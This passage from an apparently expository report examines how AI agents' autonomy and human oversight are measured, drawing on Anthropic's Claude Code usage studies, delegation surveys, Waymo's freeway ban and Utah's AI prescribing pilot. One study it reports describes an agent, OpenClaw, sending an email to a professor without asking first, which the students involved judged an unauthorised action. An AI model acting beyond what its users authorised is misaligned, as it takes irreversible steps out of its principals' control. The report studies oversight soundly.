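The paper reports no direct test of its main claim. Such a test would have the same people supervise agents for months and compare how many planted errors they caught at the start and at the end. Dissanayake and colleagues offer weak evidence against the claim. Their participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. People who often delegated work to agents also did no worse than those who rarely delegated. But a single session with 36 participants cannot rule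 out a slow decline.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers require explicit checks before consequential steps, group related actions so that people can review them together, and have users record their own view before they see the agent's. They suggest that employers schedule breaks and rotations, choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving, drop output targets that penalize careful checking, and have staff regularly do the work without AI.

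Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and logs would not be enough, because reading an explanation takes the same limited attention, and the explanation may itself be wrong or create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study gives this argument some support. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike the extra friction the remedies add, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

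One remedy, which also serves as a measurement, is for the employer to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The employer knows which cases the reviewer should have stopped, so the result gives an estimate for the first two steps under real working conditions. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure that a missed one never takes effect.

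### Quality before and after correction

A company that looks only at finished work cannot tell a good agent from a good reviewer. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, therefore proposes recording quality twice. If r is the share of outputs that are right before review, and the reviewer catches and fixes a share c of the errors, the share that is right afterwards is

q = r + (1 − r)c

In Azevedo's example, r is 0.667 and c is 0.70, so q is 0.90. Out of 1,000 refunds, the agent gets 667 right and the reviewer corrects 233 of the other 333. Azevedo calls the ratio q/r the *masking index*. Here it is 1.35, meaning that accuracy with the reviewer is 35% higher than the agent's own accuracy. If the retailer removed the reviewer because of the 90% figure, the error rate would rise from 10% to 33%.

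Correction can also hide a decline in the agent's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and the agent's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. The accuracy of the finished work falls only from 98% to 96%, which a manager might not notice, but the reviewer now has twice as many errors to find. If her attention slips, many more errors will get through.

The formula also shows when review cannot make up for a weak agent. If the agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer fixes 65% of the errors she sees, she must review about 85% of the outputs to reach 80% accuracy. Reviewing every output would raise accuracy to only about 84%, so a company that needed 90% would have to find a better agent or a better reviewer.

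Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations and a reconstructed software workflow, and most of the simulations share the theory's assumptions. The model assumes that the reviewer's catch rate is fixed, which research on vigilance makes doubtful, and that the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did make that mistake, although they made their own judgements before the AI advised them. Measuring r also takes work, because someone has to save a sample of the agent's outputs before review and establish which were right. The two figures are still useful because the company can use them to calculate the reviewer's catch rate, which is close to override capacity.

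### More than the ability to stop

Someone who can stop a system does not necessarily control what it does, just as an electricity company can stop a factory without running it. The idea of *meaningful human control* is an attempt to define what control requires beyond the ability to stop a system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The term became central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and has since spread to other kinds of AI.

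The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons for and against acting, and if that process is the person's own. For an AI agent that handles a retailer's refunds, this means that the agent's decisions should change when the retailer has good reason to change them, and that some person should be answerable for how it decides. Liu and Xu similarly require that people understand the system, can intervene effectively and can trace responsibility for what it does.

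The judging step in override capacity covers part of the understanding that meaningful control requires, but not the responsibility. Two shops might each catch half of their agent's bad refunds, but in one a named manager sets the policy and answers for the results, while in the other a rota of temporary staff click through a queue that nobody is responsible for. Their override capacity is the same, yet only the first shop has a strong claim to meaningful control. Meaningful control applies to ordinary operation as well as emergencies, and people can retain it without steering every action.

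Meaningful human control is not yet a measure. Liu and Xu report that the term has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. An assessor can still check some parts of it, such as who may overrule the system, what that person knows about the system and whether her decisions take effect. In Liu and Xu's example, a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis. If the system cannot accept her correction and act on it, she does not have control, even if her job title gives her the final decision.

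## Usage records and surveys of how much authority people hand over

Records of ordinary use are the most direct evidence of exercised autonomy because they show what an agent did without a person and when somebody stepped in. They also avoid two problems with oversight experiments, in which people know that researchers are watching and the researchers choose the errors. Surveys can supply the limit each person would have set if asked, which the records usually lack.

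Anthropic's February 2026 study uses two sets of records. One covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it has to judge each action separately.

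### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic timed each Claude Code *turn*, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

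Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" here, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 as well, but accepts that this is not comparable with running time.

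The smooth growth is reasonable evidence that something other than the model changed. Users may have come to trust the agent or brought it bigger jobs, and the product improved. But the growth does not establish that the older models could have done more all along, because that would require knowing whether the longer turns succeeded. The staff figures do include success, but Anthropic also released better models during those months.

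Turn length is an awkward measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so looks less autonomous, while an agent that waits half an hour for a slow test looks more so. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the longest turns shortened without any individual user becoming stricter with the agent.

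### Autonomy scores from a model

For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude rate each tool call in context from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk.

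Anthropic gave Claude, the rating model, no fixed criteria for each number so that it could consider factors the researchers had not anticipated. As a result, a score of 8 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. If Claude rated everything two points too high, health checks would still rank above record retrieval, but a rule for agents "above 7" would cover some agents that it shouldn't. Even the rankings could be wrong if the error were larger for some kinds of work than for others. A new version of the rating model could also shift the average without any change in the agents.

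An agent that runs the same check every few minutes has few decisions to make, so the high score for health checks, like the thermostat's perfect record, seems to reflect mainly that no person is involved.

Claude also judged whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. It found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, in 80% of calls, and human involvement in 73%. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

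These shares are upper bounds because, in Anthropic's manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none but was nearly always right when it found no involvement. A conversation can contain a person's words when nobody is supervising, for instance when an agent is moderating a message that someone posted. The true share of calls with a visible human is therefore probably below 73%, and agents acted without one in at least a quarter of calls.

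That bound covers only involvement visible to the model. Counting people who review an agent's work later would raise the total, possibly above 73%.

Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, looked irreversible. This is reassuring about the average action but is much weaker evidence about the average agent. For example, if an agent does each job by looking things up 124 times and then emailing a customer, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with an action nobody can undo. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, especially coding agents, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

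Rare deployments are even harder to see because Anthropic protects customers' privacy by leaving out groups of actions that come from too few of them. It also cannot tell real actions from tests. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it does not know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through.

### Whether experienced users supervise less

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also went up, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

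Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

People in Yan's experiment who had to approve each action still let through 40% of the oversteps, so a user who stops clicking "approve" may not be giving up much protection. But a rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching closely.

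The simplest alternative explanation is that experienced users have longer turns, which give them more time to interrupt. If their turns last twice as long as beginners' and they are no more likely to interrupt in any given minute, the share of turns they interrupt would rise from 5% to nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²), which would account for the whole increase. Comparing interruptions per minute or per action across experience levels would show whether this explanation is correct.

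Harder tasks could also lead experienced users to interrupt more, as Anthropic acknowledges. Both interruptions and the agent's own questions become more common as tasks get more complex. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. So their choice of tasks probably explains at least some of their extra interruptions.

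The product's defaults explain part of the shift in approvals. Everyone starts with approvals on, so even people who wanted to give the system more independence from the first day would look cautious until they found the setting to change this. The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Comparing them with beginners does not show that a typical beginner will come to behave as they do.

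People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake, and some of these have little to do with oversight. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code.

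Anthropic also interprets both falling and rising intervention rates favourably. It took less frequent interventions by its own staff as a sign of greater autonomy and better results, and more frequent interruptions by more experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be true, since the staff figure tracks interventions per session over time, while the customer figure compares interruptions per turn by level of experience. But neither figure measures how many interventions were needed.

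The records show that prior approval becomes less common as users gain experience. It is not yet known whether the remaining supervision catches as many bad actions. Anthropic could test this by comparing the same users on similar tasks with approvals on and off, and counting how many harmful actions they stopped in each case.

The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. They also cannot help with errors the agent has not noticed, which most need a human check.

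### Who makes the decisions

An agent can work without interruption and still decide very little. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. They class this as highly automated, because the user hands over the whole task with minimal back-and-forth, but low in autonomy, because it leaves Claude few decisions. They had Claude rate how much decision-making the user delegated in about a million conversations from November 2025, and the average was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

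Three-quarters of API interactions counted as automated, compared with less than half of conversations in the Claude chat app, but users of the app gave Claude more autonomy on average. For example, a business that uses the API to sort thousands of documents into fixed categories has automated the job completely but left the model almost nothing to decide.

Appel and colleagues compared the ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and used internal and synthetic examples for the API. They are confident about the direction of their measures but not about exact values. The average could also hide large differences in stakes. A wrong decision in software development might break a company's website, while one in personal life management might disrupt someone's weekend plans, yet both categories scored about 3.5.

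Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions instead of giving an overall rating. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and when the job is done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

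This is more informative than a 3.4, because it separates choosing the ends from choosing the means. A manager can also check it against an actual session. But it counts naming a file and deleting a database as one decision each, so a user could make most of the decisions and miss the one that mattered.

Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

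Users with more expertise in the task got more work from each prompt. Claude rated their expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12, a raw difference of 140%. Much of this difference seems to come from other factors. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found about 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale, or about 41% over four steps.

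Expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code, so these figures do not directly explain the rise in interruptions. They do make the arithmetic explanation more plausible, because they show that some users' prompts set off much longer chains of work than others'. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so its division of decisions describes the more closely supervised part of Claude Code's use.

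#### The effect of the product

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) applies the 1 to 5 rating across products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people asked for, and the rest from people delegating more of the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

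Claude Code users also chose the most capable models more often, but this does not explain the difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model, which fits its view of autonomy as a property of the deployment. But people who already want to hand over a whole job may pick Claude Code for that reason. An experiment that assigned people to one product or the other would show how much the product contributes.

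Delegation does not always increase, either. Appel and colleagues report that the share of chat conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. They suggest that new features, such as the ability to create files, may have encouraged people to collaborate more.

### A company studying its own product

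Only Anthropic has the records needed to produce most of these figures. But it also chose the definitions, and its own model did much of the rating. Privacy rules prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying API data by hand, so even Anthropic would struggle to find some of the model's errors. Anthropic also sells the agent, which would be less attractive to buyers if a rule required approval of every action.

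The numbers are still worth keeping. Software can log turn lengths and interruptions, and these depend much less on a model's judgement than the scores for autonomy, complexity or human involvement. Anthropic itself raises several of the rival explanations, including defaults and harder tasks. Its interpretation of the numbers is the weak point, particularly where that interpretation supports advice to regulators.

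Little evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses turn length and human involvement to classify Claude Code sessions, and joins them to productivity data from the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers work for a software vendor and have their own dataset, so they offer a second view of the measures, but the dataset is private and covers the same product. Anthropic also cites a 2025 analysis of usage at the search company Perplexity, which found mostly productivity and learning tasks. That finding does not measure how much authority people give the product. Agents from other providers have different defaults and customers, so they may not show the same 20% and 40%.

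### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can ask people directly how much authority they would give AI. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. From the written answers, the researchers worked out the most autonomy each person would accept for each task. The analysis covered 1,535 responses from 448 people.

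In 74% of the responses, developers would let AI do no more than produce work that takes effect only after they sign it off. Another 10% accepted AI that decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation. About 8% of responses fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower one. Even if all of these accepted AI acting without sign-off, only about a third of responses would do so.

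The limit depended on the work. The typical developer wanted only suggestions for design and planning, and for tasks such as mentoring and communication. Developers were more willing to hand over testing and security checks, where verification is already part of the job.

Developers who identified strongly with a task gave up less control over it. One said he did not want AI to write all his code because he enjoys the challenge. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who found a task demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions. People with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, but years of software experience made no significant difference.

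Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation. Adding persistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%, so two developers on the same team may want quite different limits for reasons the survey did not measure.

Three language models from different companies classified the answers by majority vote, and their classifications closely matched those of two researchers who re-coded the answers of 67 participants. The sample is a bigger concern. Of 8,000 developers invited, 1,193 replied, and the researchers dropped 412 of them for giving too little information in their written answers. People with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented, and everyone worked for a company that encourages its use.

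#### Tasks outside software

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated one scenario in each of nine areas of life. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, travel and communication scored highest, at about 2.4, and mental health and emotional support lowest, at 1.5.

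People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and trust was the strongest predictor of how much they would delegate. Concern about privacy varied a lot between areas, but it did not predict delegation once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The respondents had all used AI before and most felt positive about it, so they may be keener to delegate than the public.

The 15% who would hand over an entire task and the similar 16% of developers' responses that accepted full automation come from different questions. Wheeler and colleagues asked about the amount of work, which is separate from the authority to commit to the result. One respondent wanted AI to do most of the work by finding and arranging appointment times, but kept the final authority by wanting it to ask before confirming any of them.

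Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep control, but the written answers only partly support this. Nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action, two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, and many asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to keep the right to review, approve or override. Others may have assumed they had that right, because they were asked how the AI should do the task, not who should make the final decision.

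#### Limits people discover in use

People may not know their limits until an agent crosses them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

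| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had rated the assignment check the highest-stakes task, but students felt little need to approve it in advance. The agent only identified a file, which students could look at before submitting anything, but the email went to someone else and nobody could unsend it. All 20 students said sending it without confirmation was the riskiest part, although many thought the email was good. Pochampally and colleagues call this unease about competent but unauthorised action *delegation regret*.

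The study used one email task and 20 students, so it cannot show whether they wanted a confirmation step because a sent email is irreversible or because writing to a professor is embarrassing. The students also gave their ratings after the agent had sent the email without asking, which may have made them want a confirmation step more than they would have beforehand.

#### Authority inside a firm

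Companies do not set one limit for everything either. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and aviation. Two of the researchers had previously rated organisations on a single five-level scale, but dropped it because organisations often relied on different safeguards in different subsystems. They now treat the scope of an agent's authority as one of eight separate dimensions.

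Authority can vary within a single system. A defence architect described letting a language model choose how to word an answer, as long as the facts came from a data layer it could not alter. The development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines saw the most value in AI for real-time recovery, where feedback arrives in seconds, and the least in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A single rating for either company would average over these differences.

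An engineering consultant recalled that engineers had extended the autonomy of an underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency stop. The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews are evidence that such arrangements exist but not of how common they are.

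### Stated limits and recorded behaviour

The surveys and usage records show a broadly similar division of labour. Most developers say they will let AI produce work if they keep control of it, and in recorded sessions people make most decisions about what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to Claude. In both the surveys and the records, more experience with AI is associated with more delegation.

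Only 26% of the developers' survey responses accepted AI acting without required sign-off, whereas experienced Claude Code users switched off every approval in over 40% of sessions. Some of the gap comes from comparing different people and different work, since the survey included mentoring and project planning. The two figures also refer to different kinds of approval. A developer who lets the agent edit files freely but reads the result before it goes into the product has still kept the right to sign off, by the survey's definition.

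That defence fails when the agent's commands take effect at once, because a developer who reviews the code later cannot stop a change the agent has already made to a live system. Such cases may be getting more common. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%, according to Anthropic's expertise study. For those sessions, switching off approvals does go beyond what most of the surveyed developers said they would accept.

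The students most wanted to approve actions that they could not undo. If the API sample is representative, only about one in 125 actions is of this kind, so an agent that asked only before those would interrupt people far less than one that asked before every action. The published share does not show whether anyone approved these actions, so it cannot be compared with what the students wanted.

Linking people's survey answers to their usage records would make a fairer comparison, and Anthropic has already done this for another purpose. In a survey launched in April 2026, it matched about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions, but it asked about their work and their expectations of AI. If Anthropic also asked which actions people would want to approve, it could check how often they had approved those actions.

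Even matched records could miss the kind of clash the students described. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but afterwards he still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it. A log would show that the agent carried out an explicit instruction, with a low autonomy score and no interruption.

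## Driving, prescribing and weapons: how regulators set limits on autonomy

The student who regretted the email had no written rule about when the agent must stop and involve a person. Regulators who license driverless cars or prescribing programs have to write such rules in advance, in terms an inspector can check, so their permits are unusually exact records of what a system may do on its own. Regulators also revise the permits after accidents or good results, and the revisions show how a system's authority changes.

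### Who drives, who takes over, and where

California's rules for driverless cars rely on SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The standard sorts driving systems into six levels by who drives, who takes over if something fails, and under what conditions the system may operate. Driving here means steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. The conditions, which can include road types, speeds and weather, make up the system's *operational design domain*.

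| Level | Who drives | Who takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | The person, with help in steering or speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
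| 5 | The system | The system | Anywhere a person could drive |

At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 she may look away but must take over when the car signals, so her safety depends on how quickly she does, which driving researchers measure as takeover time. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs a level 4 service. The software drives, brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, and operates only where regulators allow it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an extension to Waymo's operating area in Northern California on 21 November 2025. The passenger's choice of destination does not affect the level.

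The 2021 edition of J3016 advises against calling any of these cars "autonomous", partly because they obey their users' commands and do not govern themselves. Ferreira reached much the same view of robotaxis by asking who holds the mandate.

A J3016 level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and nobody has to measure it. A level 4 car therefore remains at level 4 during a test whether or not a trained driver is at the wheel to override it. California's permits, unlike the levels, distinguish between testing with and without a driver. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, 36 companies may test with a driver and six have received permission to test without one. Carrying the public requires a further deployment permit. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permission to test without a driver.

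#### Remote staff

Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote workers who respond to a car's requests for help, point out closed lanes or propose a path. The software treats their input as information and stays in control of the car. J3016 calls this remote assistance, and it does not lower the car's level of automation. J3016 distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from elsewhere in real time.

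Remote assistance affects how independently a car works. A car that requests advice once a month is more independent than one that requests it on every trip, and a worker who serves three cars can give each more attention than one who serves fifty. The J3016 level is the same in all these cases. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards for remote staff and broader data reporting, which could reveal these differences.

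Remote assistance has the same weakness as an agent's questions to its user, because both depend on the system recognizing that it needs help. For example, mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not prompt a car to request assistance.

#### The freeway ban

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe on average. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure averages over every kind of road, so a car could do very well on it and still handle one rare situation badly.

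Construction closures on freeways seem to be such a situation. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, paused them in May after cars drove into closed sections, and started bringing them back in late July. ABC7 News, in *10 freeway closure*, reports a recall of more than 3,800 cars after vehicles entered highway construction zones at least 13 times.

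The problem came back when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite the headline, the state's order covers only California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the DMV called the repeated entries an imminent hazard and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

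Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which has no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

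In J3016's terms, the ban changed only the conditions in which the cars could operate. Waymo's cars were at level 4 with the same software on both 10 and 12 November, but by the second date they had lost the authority to use a whole class of road. A regulator who tracked only the level would have recorded no change. The ban also depends on whether a person can intervene. It covers driverless operation and driverless testing, while tests with trained specialists continue (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

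The DMV closed entire freeways to Waymo, although the trouble was mostly with construction zones. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the ability that had just failed, because a car cannot avoid a closure it does not recognise. Freeways are on the map, so the software can avoid them without having to detect closures.

### A clinical scale for each action

Medicine has no equivalent of J3016 that regulators generally use, but researchers have proposed several. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* borrows directly from driving and gives each system a "Clinical Operating Domain", the procedures and conditions within which it may work. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published a five-level scale for clinical AI in general on 24 November:

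- **A0, informational support.** For example, the system finds the guideline for a drug.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends the drug.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares a prescription that is ready to send, and a clinician authorises it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It sends the prescription itself, within set limits.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It might manage a patient's treatment over months and adapt what it does along the way.

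The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the system begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, so a careless click can turn a suggestion into treatment. Liu and Liu require the clinician's authorisation at this level to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the system begins to act without anyone authorising that particular case at the time.

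A level applies to one task and one action within one workflow. The same program could be at A3 for sending appointment reminders and at A1 for choosing a dose, and moving it to a different clinic could change either level. This avoids the trouble Staufer and colleagues had in giving whole products a single number. Liu and Liu have applied the scale only to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they leave independent evaluators to test whether different raters would assign the same levels.

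### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions for it. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The state suspends some of its licensing rules for the pilot, but only for the services in the company's approved proposal (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

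The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* restricts the AI to prescribing low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and bars it from prescribing pills. The AI must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of increasingly light review by physicians. The levels in the last column come from applying Liu and Liu's definitions.

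| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Level for prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | A2 |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A3 |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | A3 |

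To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The minimum durations mean that stage 3 cannot start before 28 December 2026.

None of these conditions requires a change to the software, so the program that waits for two signatures in stage 1 can be the same one that sends prescriptions by itself in stage 2. It would score the same on a capability test in both stages, even though its authority moves from A2 to A3. A severe adverse event reduces that authority again by pausing the automated route and returning every case to physicians for prior review.

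The scale doesn't capture the later loss of oversight. Stages 2 and 3 are both at A3, yet a physician eventually sees every prescription in stage 2 and perhaps a tenth of them in stage 3. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month in stage 3 and 20 are wrong. A 10% sample would include about two of the 20. It would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one, so the audit would probably reveal a problem, but most of the affected patients would have to notice the error themselves. Patients can often tell when a cream irritates their skin, and they can stop using it.

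#### What the targets establish

Whether 95% agreement is a demanding standard depends on how the physicians work and how often they disagree with one another. They review a prescription that the AI has already written, and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* sometimes gave up correct judgements after seeing an AI's answer. The test would be stricter if the physicians formed their own view first. If two dermatologists would choose different creams for one patient in ten, 95% agreement with the AI may show little more than lenient reviewing. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore expects companies to publish the rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI beside a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Stage 1 could supply that baseline, since two physicians judge each case.

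The safety target is weaker evidence. If a serious reaction affected one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100. The restriction to low-risk creams probably protects patients more than the safety target does.

Regulators also have to make sure that evidence about one kind of decision isn't used to justify authority over another. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah now requires 250 within each group of medications, so an AI can no longer qualify to renew one kind of drug mainly by renewing another. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed.

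#### What counts as review

On 24 November Utah's AI office published a draft law that would define when a clinician has meaningfully reviewed an AI's work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and the provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

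A review is meaningful only if a provider judges each patient's own output before the patient receives it and has the power to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs;
- a review that comes once the patient already has the output;
- confirmation that the software ran or that someone filled in the form, and nothing more;
- a default under which the output takes effect unless a clinician blocks it;
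- sign-off from a clinician who faces too many outputs, or lacks the time or information to judge each one.

By this test, physicians meaningfully review prescriptions only in stage 1 of the acne pilot. That would not make the later stages illegal, because the draft allows directive and integrated autonomous systems under a temporary agreement with the state, and the pilot runs under such an agreement. But the two classes seem to overlap. The AI in stage 2 is directive because it acts under a protocol before a physician looks, and it is also integrated autonomous because it prescribes without meaningful review.

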